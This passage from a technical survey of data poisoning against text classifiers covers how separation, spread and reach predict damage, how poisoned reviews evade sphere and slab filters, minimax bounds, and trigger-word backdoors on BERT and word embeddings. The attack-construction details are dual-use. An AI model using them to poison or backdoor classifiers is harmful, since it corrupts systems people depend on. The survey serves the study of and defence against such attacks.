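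The evidence for text is thin because only two of the seven datasets in the table are text, and they are nearly identical versions of Enron. Suya and colleagues measured one other text collection, film reviews from IMDB, which also has a fairly low ratio (2.57) and high vulnerability.

Enron also fits the one-dimensional model badly. If its scores followed two normal distributions with equal spread, a ratio of 1.18 would imply an error rate of about 28%. The actual rate is 2.9%, so the classes barely overlap in the sense that the classifier rarely confuses them. A likely explanation is that most messages lie just on the correct side of the boundary, while a few with very high or low scores make the spread large. A small change in the classifier could then misclassify many messages. For text, a low ratio is therefore better read as a sign that the classes are close together relative to their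 spread than that they overlap.

### Base error is a poor guide

Suya and colleagues included Filtered Enron and Adult specifically to test whether classifiers that make few mistakes are also hard to poison. If they were, owners could use the error rate, which they already measure, to judge how vulnerable a classifier is.

Filtered Enron is the Enron dataset without the 3% of examples closest to the clean classifier's boundary. Removing them cut the base error from 2.9% to 0.2%, the lowest in the table, but the poisoned classifier still got about a third of the messages wrong. The filtering eliminated most of the existing mistakes without moving the bulk of the two classes further apart, and the ratio stayed at 1.18.

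Adult is the opposite case. Its clean classifier misclassifies about one person in five, but 3% poison adds only 3.2 points of error. The ratio is 1.45 on all test examples and 9.65 on the examples the classifier gets right. Suya and colleagues argue that the second figure is more relevant to added error, because an attacker gains nothing from an example the classifier already gets wrong. The first figure, which would suggest that Adult is nearly as vulnerable as Enron, tracks the total error after poisoning.

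This argument is reasonable, but it makes Adult weak support for the ratio as a predictor, because the result depends so heavily on which examples are included. The logistic regression results also cast doubt on the ratio. Adult's ratio on correct examples is only 4.62 there, lower than Dogfish's 5.03, yet Adult's error rises by 2.5 points and Dogfish's by 6.8.

Base error is somewhat more informative about attacks on one group within a dataset. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive article from the same research team, describes experiments on artificial two-dimensional data with adjustable class separation and label noise. The attacker added poisoned examples until the classifier mislabelled at least half of a chosen group. When the clean classifier was inaccurate, almost every group was easy to attack. When it was accurate, the difficulty varied widely. Groups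 at the edge of a class were often easy, while one in the middle took over 800 poisoned examples. The article also reports attacks on groups in Adult. In two of these groups, the clean classifier labelled all the low earners correctly, but the attack took 281 poisoned examples for divorced craft-repair workers and 1,490 for people who had never married. Targeted attacks are therefore a concern when base error is high, and can still be easy when it is low.

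### Correlation or cause?

Suya and colleagues caution that their comparison shows correlation, not causation. The seven datasets differ in many other ways, including size, number of features and subject matter. To get closer to a causal test, they changed the ratio of MNIST 1–7 directly. They selected the 3% of correctly classified examples nearest to the boundary and replaced the examples furthest from the boundary with repeated copies of these. With ten copies of each, this replaced 30% of the data.

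As the number of copies rose from zero to ten, the ratio of separation to spread fell from 6.25 to 4.55, and the error added by 3% poison rose from 2.4 to 8.1 points. The error before poisoning stayed between 1.0% and 1.4%, so a change in initial accuracy cannot explain the result.

The experiment did not isolate the ratio completely, because separation over reach also fell, from 0.23 to 0.12. In a second experiment, Suya and colleagues doubled the permitted range of pixel values without changing the clean data. Separation over reach again fell to 0.12, but the error increase was only 3.6 points. Most of the rise to 8.1 points in the first experiment therefore probably came from bringing the classes closer together relative to their spread. Part of that effect arose because the copies also went into the test data, so any given movement of the boundary would cross more test examples. This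 is decent evidence of a causal effect on one image dataset, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on text.

The datasets that seem robust may also be less robust than these results suggest. An optimal attack should never do worse with a larger share of poisoned data, but several of the four attacks did on Enron, so stronger attacks must exist. On MNIST 1–7, no attack raised the error above 3.6%, but Suya and colleagues computed an approximate upper bound of 20.1%. A better attack might therefore narrow the differences in the table.

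The Lethal Dose Conjecture, which Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed in 2022, also suggests that overlapping classes are easier to poison. It says that, when an attack targets a single test example, a dataset of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned examples proportional to N/n, where n is the number of clean examples that the most efficient learner needs to classify the test example correctly. Classes that are close together usually take more examples to learn, so n should be larger and the tolerance lower. The value of n is usually unknown, but Suya and colleagues see class separation and spread as a first step towards explaining what determines it. They also think that the conjecture may overstate the danger of indiscriminate attacks, because one set of poisoned examples has to make the classifier mislabel many different texts.

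### Does the pattern hold for neural networks?

A neural classifier that ends in a linear layer also has a separation and a spread, calculated from the network's features instead of word counts. Better features might therefore make a classifier harder to poison. Suya and colleagues tested this by training image networks for different lengths of time, freezing them, and training linear classifiers on their features to tell trucks from ships. As the features improved, the classes moved apart and poisoning did less damage. The correlation between added error and the ratio of separation to spread was −0.98. It weakened to −0.66 in a more realistic test, where the networks' training data contained no trucks or ships.

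The pattern is less reliable when the attacker can poison the training of the whole network. Suya and colleagues compared published attack results on MNIST, with all ten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With similar simple networks, MNIST had the higher ratio (4.58 against 0.24) and the smaller error increase (1.1 points against 4.3). They then compared the results of a stronger attack on the same MNIST network and a deeper CIFAR-10 network. CIFAR-10 had the higher ratio (6.36), but its error still rose more (13.7 points against 9.6). The ratio may be useful for comparing datasets under one architecture, but it can be misleading when the architectures differ.

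In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later studied attacks on individual test images. They measured how consistently a network classified each image correctly throughout many training runs on clean data. For aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, targeted attacks with 1% poison succeeded 94% of the time on the least consistently classified images and 47% of the time on the most consistent. The network's final confidence in the correct label did not predict which images were vulnerable. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, consistency did not reliably predict vulnerability either, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to undertrained networks.

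For text, the closest extension is Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*. They looked for the smallest number of training labels an attacker would have to flip to change a linear classifier's verdict on one test text. Finding the exact number is computationally intractable for large datasets, so they calculated upper bounds, using both bag-of-words features and features from the neural language model BERT. The average upper bounds, as a share of the training set, were:

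| Dataset | Bag of words | BERT features |
|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 25.4% | 16.5% |
| Tweet (sentiment) | 23.6% | 21.1% |
| Speech (hate speech) | 11.1% | 9.3% |
| Essays (essay scoring) | 4.2% | 3.0% |

On a fifth dataset, the bound was slightly higher with BERT features (18.4% against 17.3%), although the two versions differed in size. BERT features therefore did not make these attacks noticeably harder, and on most of the datasets they seem to have made them slightly easier. One possible reason is that BERT supplies 768 features, compared with 300 in the bag-of-words version, which gives a linear classifier more ways to fit one odd label without changing its other predictions. The true minimum could be far below any of these figures, since most of the corresponding lower bounds are close to zero. The results also provide little evidence about indiscriminate attacks,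 for which the effect of neural text features remains largely untested.

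## How do varied and uninformative words give an attacker room?

Most words in film reviews are unrelated to whether the reviewer liked the film, so honest reviews differ in thousands of irrelevant ways. Any filter that removes unusual texts has to tolerate these differences, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance by adding texts with unusual patterns of the words that do relate to the reviewer's opinion.

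### Two ways to measure "unusual"

Steinhardt and colleagues study two filters that start from the centroid of each class, which is the average feature vector of the texts with that label. If "superb" appears in 3% of unfavourable reviews, the unfavourable centroid has the value 0.03 for "superb".

The sphere filter keeps an example if it lies within a radius r of its own class's centroid:

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r

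Here x is the text's feature vector, y is its label and μ_y is the centroid of that class. The distance between x and μ_y is the square root of the sum of their squared differences for each word.

The slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two centroids:

|(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ_−y)| ≤ s

The vector μ_−y is the centroid of the other class. For each word, the formula multiplies the text's deviation from its class average by the difference between the two class averages. A word equally common in both classes therefore contributes nothing.

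The defender chooses r and s so that the filters discard a fixed share of the training data. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) discard 5% of each class.

### A hundred useful words and 80,000 useless ones

An invented example shows how irrelevant words loosen the sphere filter. Suppose each word is present (1) or absent (0), independently of the others. If a share p of the texts in a class contain a word, that word adds p(1 − p) to the average squared distance from the centroid.

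Start with a vocabulary of 100 informative words, each present in 20% of unfavourable reviews and 30% of favourable ones. The attacker wants to insert reviews that are full of these words but labelled "unfavourable". The average squared distance for honest unfavourable reviews is 100 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16. A review with k of the words has a squared distance of

k × 0.8² + (100 − k) × 0.2² = 4 + 0.6k

A sphere filter with a squared radius of 16 therefore allows at most 20 informative words, the average number in an unfavourable review.

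If the vocabulary also includes 80,000 irrelevant words, each present in 0.1% of the reviews in both classes, a typical review contains 80 of them. Each word adds about 0.001 to the average squared distance, but together they add 80, raising the total to 96. The defender has to enlarge the sphere, or the filter will discard almost every honest review. A review with all 100 informative words and no irrelevant ones has a squared distance of only 64, so it now passes easily.

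| Review labelled "unfavourable" | Informative words | Irrelevant words | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical honest review | 20 | 80 | 96 |
| Poisoned review | 100 | 31 | 95 |

The room comes from the words that the attacker leaves out. Each irrelevant word in a review uses up about 1.0 of the allowance, and each additional informative word uses up 0.6. By dropping 49 of the usual 80 irrelevant words, the attacker can add 80 informative ones. (A squared radius of exactly 96 would still discard about half of the honest reviews, so a real filter would probably be looser and leave even more room.)

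Steinhardt and colleagues protected a classifier of IMDB film reviews with both filters and let the defender use the true centroids, which no real defender would know. Adding 3% poison still raised the error from 12% to 23%. With the same protection on MNIST 1–7, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. They attribute IMDB's weakness to its vocabulary of 89,527 words, many of them irrelevant, which enlarges the set of points the filters allow without separating the classes correspondingly further.

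That explanation fits the example, but they did not test it by removing the irrelevant words and repeating the attack. Vocabulary size alone is also a poor predictor of the damage. Enron has only about 5,100 distinct words, yet Suya and colleagues report that, with both filters in place, 3% poison adds 25.6 percentage points of error on Enron and 19.1 on IMDB.

The attacker's room depends as much on how common the irrelevant words are as on how many there are. By leaving out a word that appears in a share p of texts, the attacker gains p(1 − p) − p² = p(1 − 2p) of squared distance. This gain is largest for words that appear in a quarter of texts and falls to zero for words that appear in half. One word that appears in a quarter of texts gives the attacker as much room as about 125 words that each appear in 0.1% of texts. *Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through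 Visual Analytics* (2019) gives limited evidence that common words also matter in practice. In its case study of a spam filter, the poisoned messages in the training data varied widely in their use of words such as "will" and "email", but the data contained only 400 genuine e-mails.

### What the slab filter still stops

The slab filter would reject the poisoned review in the table. The class averages differ by 0.1 for each informative word and not at all for irrelevant words, so a review with k informative words gets a slab distance of 0.1 × |k − 20|. The number of informative words in honest unfavourable reviews has a standard deviation of 4, so a threshold that discards roughly 5% of these reviews admits those with 13 to 27 informative words, however many irrelevant words the vocabulary contains.

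But the slab filter is weak against rare words that are informative. Suppose a few hundred of the 80,000 rare words appear in 0.1% of unfavourable reviews and 0.3% of favourable ones. They are three times as common in favourable reviews, so training might give them larger weights than the common informative words, which are only 1.5 times as common there. The slab filter uses the plain difference in frequency, which is 0.002 for these words and 0.1 for the common ones, so fifty of the rare words count about as much as one common word. An attacker could write a review with 20 common informative words and 80 of these rare ones, and it would pass both filters.

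This may partly explain why the slab filter adds little protection on real text. Koh and colleagues found that it reduced the error from their attack by only a few percentage points. They consider the sphere filter essential because it limits how far poisoned examples can lie from the clean ones.

### From reach to error

What matters for the damage is how far the allowed set extends in the direction that changes the classifier's score. Suya and colleagues measure this reach as the largest value of w·x in the allowed set minus the smallest, where w is the clean classifier's list of weights. (In the one-dimensional model discussed earlier, this full length is 2u.)

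For Enron without filters, they let each word's count take any value between the lowest and highest found in the data. The reach is then a simple sum over the vocabulary:

reach = Σ |weight of word| × (highest count − lowest count)

Every word with a nonzero weight adds to the reach, including irrelevant words that have a small weight by chance. For example, 80,000 present-or-absent words with weights of +0.001 or −0.001 would add 80 to the reach and, on average, nothing to the separation. An attacker could use all of that reach by writing a message that contains every word whose weight has the right sign, much like the dictionary attack on SpamBayes.

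The reach leads to a general limit on the damage, which does not require the scores to follow a normal distribution:

error after poisoning ≤ clean loss + ε × loss at the far end of the allowed set

The clean loss is the clean classifier's average loss on clean text. The loss at the far end is the largest loss that the same classifier could have on any allowed example. With the hinge loss, this is at most 1 plus the reach, provided that the allowed set has examples on both sides of the boundary. Leaving aside regularisation, which adds another term, the limit follows in four steps:

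1. A misclassified text has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate cannot be higher than the average loss on clean text.
2. Losses are never negative, so the average loss on clean text cannot be higher than the whole training objective, which also includes ε times the average loss on the poison.
3. Training minimises that objective, so the poisoned classifier's total cannot be higher than the total the clean classifier would have on the same poisoned data.
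4. The clean classifier's loss on each poisoned example is at most its loss at the far end.

With a clean loss of 0.05 and a far-end loss of 5, a 3% poison share cannot raise the error above 20%. With a far-end loss of 50, the limit is 155%, which has no effect because error cannot exceed 100%.

The third step works for any fixed classifier, so a defender can look for one that gives a tighter limit. Suya and colleagues did this to get upper bounds of 20.1% for MNIST 1–7 and 34.9% for Dogfish. These bounds are approximate because they rely on the loss on new examples being close to the loss on the clean training data.

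Suya and colleagues compare datasets by dividing the separation by the reach. The ratio is 0.23 for MNIST 1–7, so the allowed set is about four times as long as the distance between the class averages. The ratio is 0.01 for Enron, where the allowed set is about 100 times as long as that distance, and 0.002 for IMDB, where it is about 500 times as long.

There is some direct evidence that a longer reach causes more damage. Suya and colleagues widened the pixel range on MNIST 1–7 to as much as ten times the real maximum. The ratio fell to 0.02, and the error added by 3% poison rose from 2.4 to 15.6 points.

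Shortening the reach helped Enron much less. The sphere and slab filters together raised its ratio of separation to reach from 0.01 to 0.11, but the added error only fell from 31.9 to 25.6 points. On MNIST 4–9, which has a similar ratio of 0.14 without any filter, 3% poison adds only 6.6 points. Most of Enron's remaining weakness probably comes from its low ratio of separation to spread, which stayed at 1.18 after filtering.

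### Whole words and readable text

Most attack methods first search for the most damaging feature vector and then turn it into word counts. The vector may include a count of 0.01 for a word, but a real text contains the word once or not at all. Koh and colleagues round each value up or down at random so that the average stays the same, which gives 0.01 a 1% chance of becoming 1.

Rounding tends to push texts away from the centroid. A value x between 0 and 1 adds x² to a vector's squared length before rounding and x on average afterwards. If the ideal attack uses 10,000 words at 0.01 each, they add 1 to the squared length before rounding and about 100 afterwards, so a text that was well inside the sphere can end up outside it. Requiring whole-number counts doesn't weaken the attack in the earlier example, because the poisoned review contains each informative word exactly once.

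An attacker can also plan for the rounding. Koh and colleagues limited the expected squared distance after rounding in their search, which favored values already close to whole numbers. On Enron, this raised the error by a few percentage points compared with ordinary rounding. The earlier attack by Steinhardt and colleagues used a smaller sphere to leave a safety margin, which made it less effective.

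It is unclear how well whole-number word counts protect against the best possible attack. On both Enron and IMDB, Steinhardt and colleagues' attack caused much less loss than their upper bound. The bound is too high because it allows fractional words, and the attack is probably too weak because finding the best whole-number text is computationally hard. IMDB was so large that their solver could not find even an approximate solution, and they had to use random rounding there as well.

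None of these attacks has to produce readable text. A readability requirement would limit the attacker, because sentences need ordinary words and each one uses up some of the allowance. In the earlier example, a review that had to keep 60 of its usual 80 irrelevant words could contain at most 53 informative words instead of 100.

Newell, Potharaju and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practicality of Integrity Attacks on Document-Level Sentiment Analysis*, criticized earlier research for using synthetic or pre-processed data. They attacked sentiment classifiers whose owners clean the text, label it and extract features before training. Existing attacks had to be improved to work under these conditions, but the improved versions were effective on two Twitter datasets and one Android dataset.

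### Would different features help?

The most obvious remedy is a smaller vocabulary. Removing the 80,000 irrelevant words from the example would bring the limit back down to 20 informative words. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) recommends using fewer features, based on a more general theorem, but its experiments use synthetic data and images of digits rather than text. The Enron dataset suggests that a moderate reduction is not enough, since its vocabulary of about 5,100 words already leaves plenty of room for poisoning.

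The defender also has to decide which words to keep. *Is feature selection secure against training data poisoning?* (2015) describes attackers who contaminate the training data to control which features the defender selects. Choosing the vocabulary from a separate, trusted collection would avoid this, but could miss words that matter in the new data.

Reweighting the words can make things better or worse. A common scheme called tf-idf multiplies each word's count by the logarithm of the total number of texts divided by the number that contain the word. In the example, this multiplies the rare irrelevant words by 6.9 and the informative ones by only 1.4. The average squared distance rises to about 3,840, and a review with all 100 informative words uses only about 123 of that. The attacker can then also keep 78 of the usual 80 irrelevant words, so the poisoned review looks much more normal.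 (Many systems go on to scale every text to the same length, which limits how far any one text can reach.)

A defender could do the opposite and have the filter count irrelevant words at a tenth of their normal value. The filter would then admit at most 21 informative words. But it would also admit a text with no informative words and more than 1,200 rare ones, which makes a dictionary attack easier. The defender would need to be confident that the words given less weight are irrelevant.

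Pretrained embeddings replace the vocabulary with a few hundred numbers computed by a model already trained on other text. The simplest version averages the vectors of a text's words. A text's score is then the average of its words' scores, so adding words to the vocabulary extends the reach only if their scores are more extreme than any existing ones. But the separation may shrink too. Suppose words of praise score +1, words of criticism score −1 and all others score 0. If favourable reviews contain 10% praise and 5% criticism, and unfavourable reviews the reverse, the class averages are only 0.1 apart. The reach is 2, because an attacker can write a text made entirely of praise or entirely of criticism. The ratio of separation to reach is therefore 0.05, which is higher than Enron's but still low.

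The best evidence that better features help against indiscriminate attacks still comes from work by Suya and colleagues on images of trucks and ships. The ratio of separation to reach tracked the added error as closely as the ratio of separation to spread did, and more closely when the networks had not trained on trucks or ships (a correlation of −0.90). These tests let the attacker choose any feature values within the range of the clean data, even values no real image could produce. An attacker who has to find a real text with the desired embedding would have less freedom, so neural text features might be safer than these tests suggest.

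The tests on text are less encouraging, though most concern other kinds of attack. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, BERT features did not make it noticeably harder to change the verdict on a single text by flipping labels. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) compared five classifiers of IMDB reviews, using "powerful" as the trigger word and a poison rate of 1%. The backdoor worked every time on BERT but never on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, or on the three older types of model. *A Compound Data Poisoning Technique with Significant Adversarial Effects* reports a success rate of about 90% against sentiment classifiers built on transformers, the type of network that includes BERT, after poisoning 0.5% of the training set. A backdoor only needs the classifier to respond strongly to one pattern, so these results do not settle whether features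 like BERT's protect against a general loss of accuracy.

Attackers can also exploit word embeddings from an outside source. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (2021) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a text classifier by changing the vector of a single word. The classifier's output stays the same for text without that word.

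## How much error does a given share of poisoned examples cause?

The general upper bound on poisoning damage is the clean loss plus ε times the highest loss on any example in the allowed set. For text, this bound is often useless when calculated with the clean classifier, because that classifier's highest loss can be enormous. Steinhardt and colleagues get a tighter bound by searching for the classifier that minimizes it. Their search also produces a set of poisoned examples, which gives a lower bound on the worst possible damage.

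### The minimax bound

Steinhardt and colleagues aim to bound the loss on new text after the worst attack possible with a poisoned share of ε. They cannot calculate that loss directly, so they approximate it with the average loss on the clean training examples. The two are close if the training set is large and regularisation keeps the weights small. Otherwise, an attacker might make the classifier overfit, and the approximation would fail.

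Next, they add ε times the average loss on the poisoned examples, which can only raise the total. The increase is very small if the classifier ends up fitting the poisoned examples, because their loss is then close to zero.

Apart from regularisation, the total is now what training minimises, provided that the filter keeps all the clean examples. (Real filters discard some, but this should matter little unless the filter is very strict.) The worst case is therefore

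M = max over poison sets of [ min over classifiers of ( clean loss + ε × average poison loss ) ]

M is hard to compute, because the attacker has to anticipate how training will respond to every possible poison set. The last step is to swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the defender commits to a classifier first and the attacker responds. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the swap can only raise the value. It also makes the attacker's problem much simpler. Against a fixed classifier, the best poison set is εn copies of whichever allowed example has the largest loss. This gives

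M ≤ min over classifiers of ( clean loss + ε × largest loss on any allowed example )

The limit depends on the classifier used to calculate it, as an example with invented numbers shows. At a 3% poisoned share, a clean classifier with a clean loss of 0.05 and a largest loss of 50 gives a useless limit of 1.55. A more cautious classifier that gives little weight to rare words might have a clean loss of 0.15 and a largest loss of 6, which gives a limit of 0.33. No attack at this share could then push the error much above 33%, even though the defender never uses the cautious classifier.

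The ceiling is never above 1 + ε, because a classifier with all its weights at zero has a hinge loss of exactly 1 on every example.

### One search, two results

Steinhardt and colleagues search for the minimum in εn rounds, starting from a classifier with zero weights. In each round, the program finds the allowed example on which the current classifier has the largest loss and adds it to a list. It also records the value of the sum in the formula for that classifier, then adjusts the weights to reduce the sum.

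At the end, the lowest recorded sum is the ceiling, and the list is a candidate attack with exactly the permitted number of examples. Training a classifier on the clean data plus the list gives a floor for M, because the worst attack is at least as damaging as this one.

Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the gap between the floor and the ceiling is at most the search's average regret, which is how much worse per round its sequence of classifiers did than the best single classifier would have done. With suitable step sizes, the average regret shrinks at least in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. The proof assumes that the loss is convex, which rules out training a whole neural network, and that a program finds the worst allowed example every time.

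Both conditions hold for a linear image classifier. On MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish, with both the sphere and slab filters in place and the true centroids known, the candidate attack almost reached the ceiling, and the ceiling was low. With 30% poison (about 3,900 images added to 13,007 for MNIST 1–7, and 540 added to 1,800 for Dogfish), the certified maximum error was 7% for MNIST 1–7 and 10% for Dogfish. The highest error that any attack achieved on either dataset was 4%. These figures are low largely because of the filters. Without them, the ceiling for MNIST 1–7 is 20.1% with only 3% poison.

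For text, the program cannot reliably find the worst allowed example because word counts must be whole numbers. This leaves a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds on damage for both Enron and IMDB. The true worst case lies within that gap, so the measured damage to text classifiers is best read as a minimum for what a capable attacker could do.

### What 3% does to text

Adding 750 poisoned reviews to IMDB's 25,000 training reviews, a 3% share, raised the classifier's error from 12% to 23%. The test set also has 25,000 reviews, so the poisoned classifier made about 2,750 more mistakes on it. The attack depended on carefully designed word counts. Steinhardt and colleagues had no success when they inserted copies of clean reviews with the opposite label.

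They also found Enron much easier to attack than the image datasets. Its training set has 4,137 messages, so 3% is 124 messages. In later experiments by Suya and colleagues, poisoning that share raised the error from 2.9% to 34.8% without a filter. About 30% of the messages in Enron are spam, so a program that labelled every message legitimate would make fewer mistakes than the poisoned classifier.

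The table shows the added error divided by the share of poisoned examples for the main published results on text. That share is 3% in every row except the first, where it is about 1%.

| Dataset and source | Filter in place | Error before (%) | Error after (%) | Added error (points) | Added error per point of poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamBayes, Nelson and colleagues | None | – | – | about 18 | about 18 |
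| IMDB, Steinhardt and colleagues | Sphere and slab, true centroids | 12 | 23 | 11 | 3.7 |
| IMDB, Koh and colleagues | Five filters, one at a time | 12 | 29 | 17 | 5.7 |
| Enron, Koh and colleagues | Five filters, one at a time | 3 | 24 | 21 | 7.0 |
| Enron, Suya and colleagues | Sphere and slab | 3.2 | 28.8 | 25.6 | 8.5 |
| Enron, Suya and colleagues | None | 2.9 | 34.8 | 31.9 | 10.6 |

The SpamBayes row is a rough conversion. The filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, which comes to about 18 points of total error if half of all mail is legitimate. The attack messages were also about 300 times as long as ordinary ones. For IMDB, Suya and colleagues cite a higher increase, 19.1 points, from the 2022 journal version of Koh and colleagues' work.

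Excluding SpamBayes, each percentage point of poisoned examples added roughly 4 to 11 percentage points of error. That range comes from two datasets, one type of classifier and one share of poisoned examples, so it is a poor guide to the error at 0.1% or 10%.

### When an attack counts as effective

Researchers usually call an indiscriminate attack effective if the added error exceeds the poison share. In every row of the table, the added error is well above the poison share. But at a 3% share, the best attacks on MNIST 1–7 and MNIST 6–9 add only 2.4 and 2.7 points of error, and those on Adult barely exceed the share, adding 3.2 points.

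Random label errors rarely reduce accuracy by more than the percentage of examples mislabeled. Khan and Abusaqer randomly mislabeled 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images in two datasets and trained three types of classifier on each version. Accuracy fell by more than the poisoned percentage in only one of the 18 combinations, where a linear support vector machine classifying pictures of clothing lost 5.15 points at 5% poisoning. Dividing the altered images by the unaltered ones instead gives a poisoned share of 5.26%, slightly more than the loss.

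The test is only a convention, and it ignores how accurate the classifier was to begin with. Suya and colleagues suggest that the ratio of added error to initial error might matter more in security-critical uses. By that measure, the attack on MNIST 1–7 is worse than the 2017 attack on IMDB. The MNIST attack fails the usual test but triples the error rate, from 1.2% to 3.6%, while the IMDB attack does not quite double it.

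### How damage grows with the share

Suya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, allowing more poison never weakens an optimal attack. One condition is that the attacker may insert any example that occurs in clean data. Suppose the best attack uses a 2% share but the attacker may use 3%. The attacker can fill the remaining 1% with clean-looking and poisoned examples in the same proportions as the existing training set. This multiplies the training loss by a constant, so training produces the same classifier.

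Each additional percentage point of poison raises the minimax ceiling by no more than the previous point did. This is because the sum in the formula is a straight line in ε for any one classifier, and the minimum of many straight lines can bend downwards but not upwards.

Actual error does not have to follow this pattern, because the classifier can change abruptly. In the one-dimensional model with class means 2 apart and a reach of 60, the added error jumps from less than 0.1 points to 68 points as the poisoned share passes about 2.6%, and more poison adds no further error. Poison can also become more effective as its share grows if it shifts the filter's boundaries. When Steinhardt and colleagues made the filters estimate the centroids from poisoned data, MNIST 1–7 remained safe up to a share of about 5%, but its error reached 40% at a share of 30%.

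The measured curves are mostly straight or flattening. Without a filter, MNIST 1–7 gained 2.4 points of error at a 3% share and 7.7 points at 10%, which is nearly proportional. On Dogfish, the first 1% of poison added 3.5 points to the error on clean training data, and the next 2% added only 2.9. (The error on test data rose by 8.7 points at a share of 0.1%, or about two images, but those attacks had overfitted to the test set.)

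Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested a much wider range of shares on images of all ten digits. With pixel values limited to the range found in clean images, accuracy fell by the following number of points:

| Classifier | 3% poison | 10% poison | 100% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 11.3 | 26.8 | 29.0 |
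| Fully connected network | 3.3 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Convolutional network | 5.9 | 12.5 | 13.3 |

Increasing the poison from 10% to 100% added very little error in all three cases. This is partly because the attack tries to make training produce one particular bad classifier, and once training gets close to it, more poison has little effect. An attacker with a larger budget could aim for a worse classifier.

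### The poison needed to reach a chosen classifier

Aiming for a particular classifier makes it possible to prove how much poison an attack needs. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, derive a minimum by comparing the target with any rival classifier. Training will not choose the target as long as the rival has a lower total loss. The target usually fits the clean data worse, and each poisoned example can close only part of that gap. Leaving out regularisation,

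poison count ≥ (target's total clean loss − rival's total clean loss) / (largest amount by which the rival's loss exceeds the target's on any allowed example)

If the target model's total loss on the clean data is 500 higher than a rival model's, and no allowed example favours the target over the rival by more than 10, the attacker needs at least 50 poisoned examples. The minimum is smaller when a single example can favour the target by more. Every rival gives a valid minimum, so the researchers keep the highest one they find.

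They compared these minimums with the number of examples their own attack used against linear support vector machines. The percentages are shares of the clean training set.

| Dataset | Error of target classifier | Proven minimum | Used by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | about 5% | 874 (6.7%) | 1,737 (13.4%) |
| MNIST 1–7 | about 10% | 3,850 (29.6%) | 5,458 (42.0%) |
| Dogfish | about 10% | 15 (0.8%) | 32 (1.8%) |
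| Dogfish | about 30% | 83 (4.6%) | 169 (9.4%) |

The minimum number of poisoned examples applies to one target classifier, and another classifier with a similar error rate may take far fewer to reach. In the 2023 experiments on MNIST 1–7, a 10% share of poisoned examples, or about 1,300 images, produced an error of 8.9%. This number of images is a third of the proven minimum for the target with an error of about 10%.

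Lu and colleagues derive a threshold for the share of poisoned examples that holds even if the attacker can submit examples of any size. For logistic regression, training settles on the attacker's target weights only if the poisoned and clean examples pull on those weights equally in opposite directions. Bad target weights produce a high loss on clean data, and shrinking them all would usually reduce that loss, so the poisoned examples have to push the weights back up.

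A poisoned example with a score of s in the direction of its label pushes with a force of s/(1 + e^s). This is never more than about 0.28. An example with a score near zero has little leverage, and one with a very high score has almost no loss left to reduce. The smallest share that can produce the target is therefore

ε = (average push of the clean examples towards smaller weights) / 0.28

With a clean push of 0.056, for instance, the attacker needs a share of at least 20%.

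A poisoned share below this threshold is not necessarily safe. Halving all the weights and the bias lowers the threshold without changing any classification, although the poisoned examples then need feature values twice as large to get the same scores. An attack can also do a lot of damage without reaching its target. For the convolutional network, Lu and colleagues estimated a threshold of 98% for a target that would lower accuracy by 24.8 points, but a 3% share lowered it by 9.6 points when pixel values were unlimited.

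### Neural text classifiers

All the text results in the table of added error come from linear classifiers or SpamBayes. Few studies seem to have tested indiscriminate attacks on neural text classifiers, and there is no good estimate of how much error each percentage point of poisoned examples adds.

Recent experiments on these classifiers mostly concern other kinds of attack. *BhashaGuard* (2026) describes two backdoors for transformer-based Hindi classifiers, one triggered by a valid but uncommon word and the other by a short, natural sentence. In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, BERT's accuracy on clean film review sentences fell by at most 2.3 points. This is weak evidence that BERT resists indiscriminate attacks, because backdoors are meant to preserve accuracy on clean text.

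The image results suggest that neural networks may be harder to poison in this way. At a 3% share, the two networks in the digit experiments lost 3.3 and 5.9 points, compared with 11.3 for logistic regression. But these estimates depend heavily on the quality of the attack. The same convolutional network lost only 1.1 points under an earlier method, and Lu and colleagues conclude that existing attacks could still be improved.

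The minimax bound applies to a linear classifier trained on the features of a frozen network. Calculating it exactly is hard because a defender would have to search for the text whose features give the largest loss. Allowing any feature values within a fixed range that covers all real texts would make the calculation easy but raise the bound.

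## Does removing unusual training examples raise the cost of an attack?

Sanitisation filters score training examples by how unusual they look and discard the highest scorers. They stop many attackers who don't account for them. Against attackers who do, they have helped a lot on some image datasets but only a little on text. They fall short partly because they usually have to learn what is normal from data that already contains the poison.

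### Learning what is normal from poisoned data

Steinhardt and colleagues tested the sphere and slab filters on MNIST 1–7 with 30% poison. The error was at most 4% when the filters used the true class centroids, but 40% when they estimated the centroids from the poisoned data. On Dogfish, the same share of poison raised the error from 1% to 22% when the filters used estimated centroids.

Poison weakens these filters by moving the centroids. In an invented example, the true centroid of unfavourable reviews is at −1 on a horizontal axis and that of favourable reviews is at +1, with equally many reviews in each class. The attacker adds reviews labelled "unfavourable", all at one point 2.6 units above the favourable centroid. If the attacker adds 30 of these for every 100 clean reviews, they make up 37.5% of the unfavourable class, and the estimated centroid of that class moves 37.5% of the way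 towards them. This also tilts the line between the two centroids, along which the slab filter measures distance.

| Centroids used by the filter | Slab distance of the poison | Distance of the poison from its class centroid |
|---|---|---|
| True | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Estimated with 3% poison | 3.2 | 3.1 |
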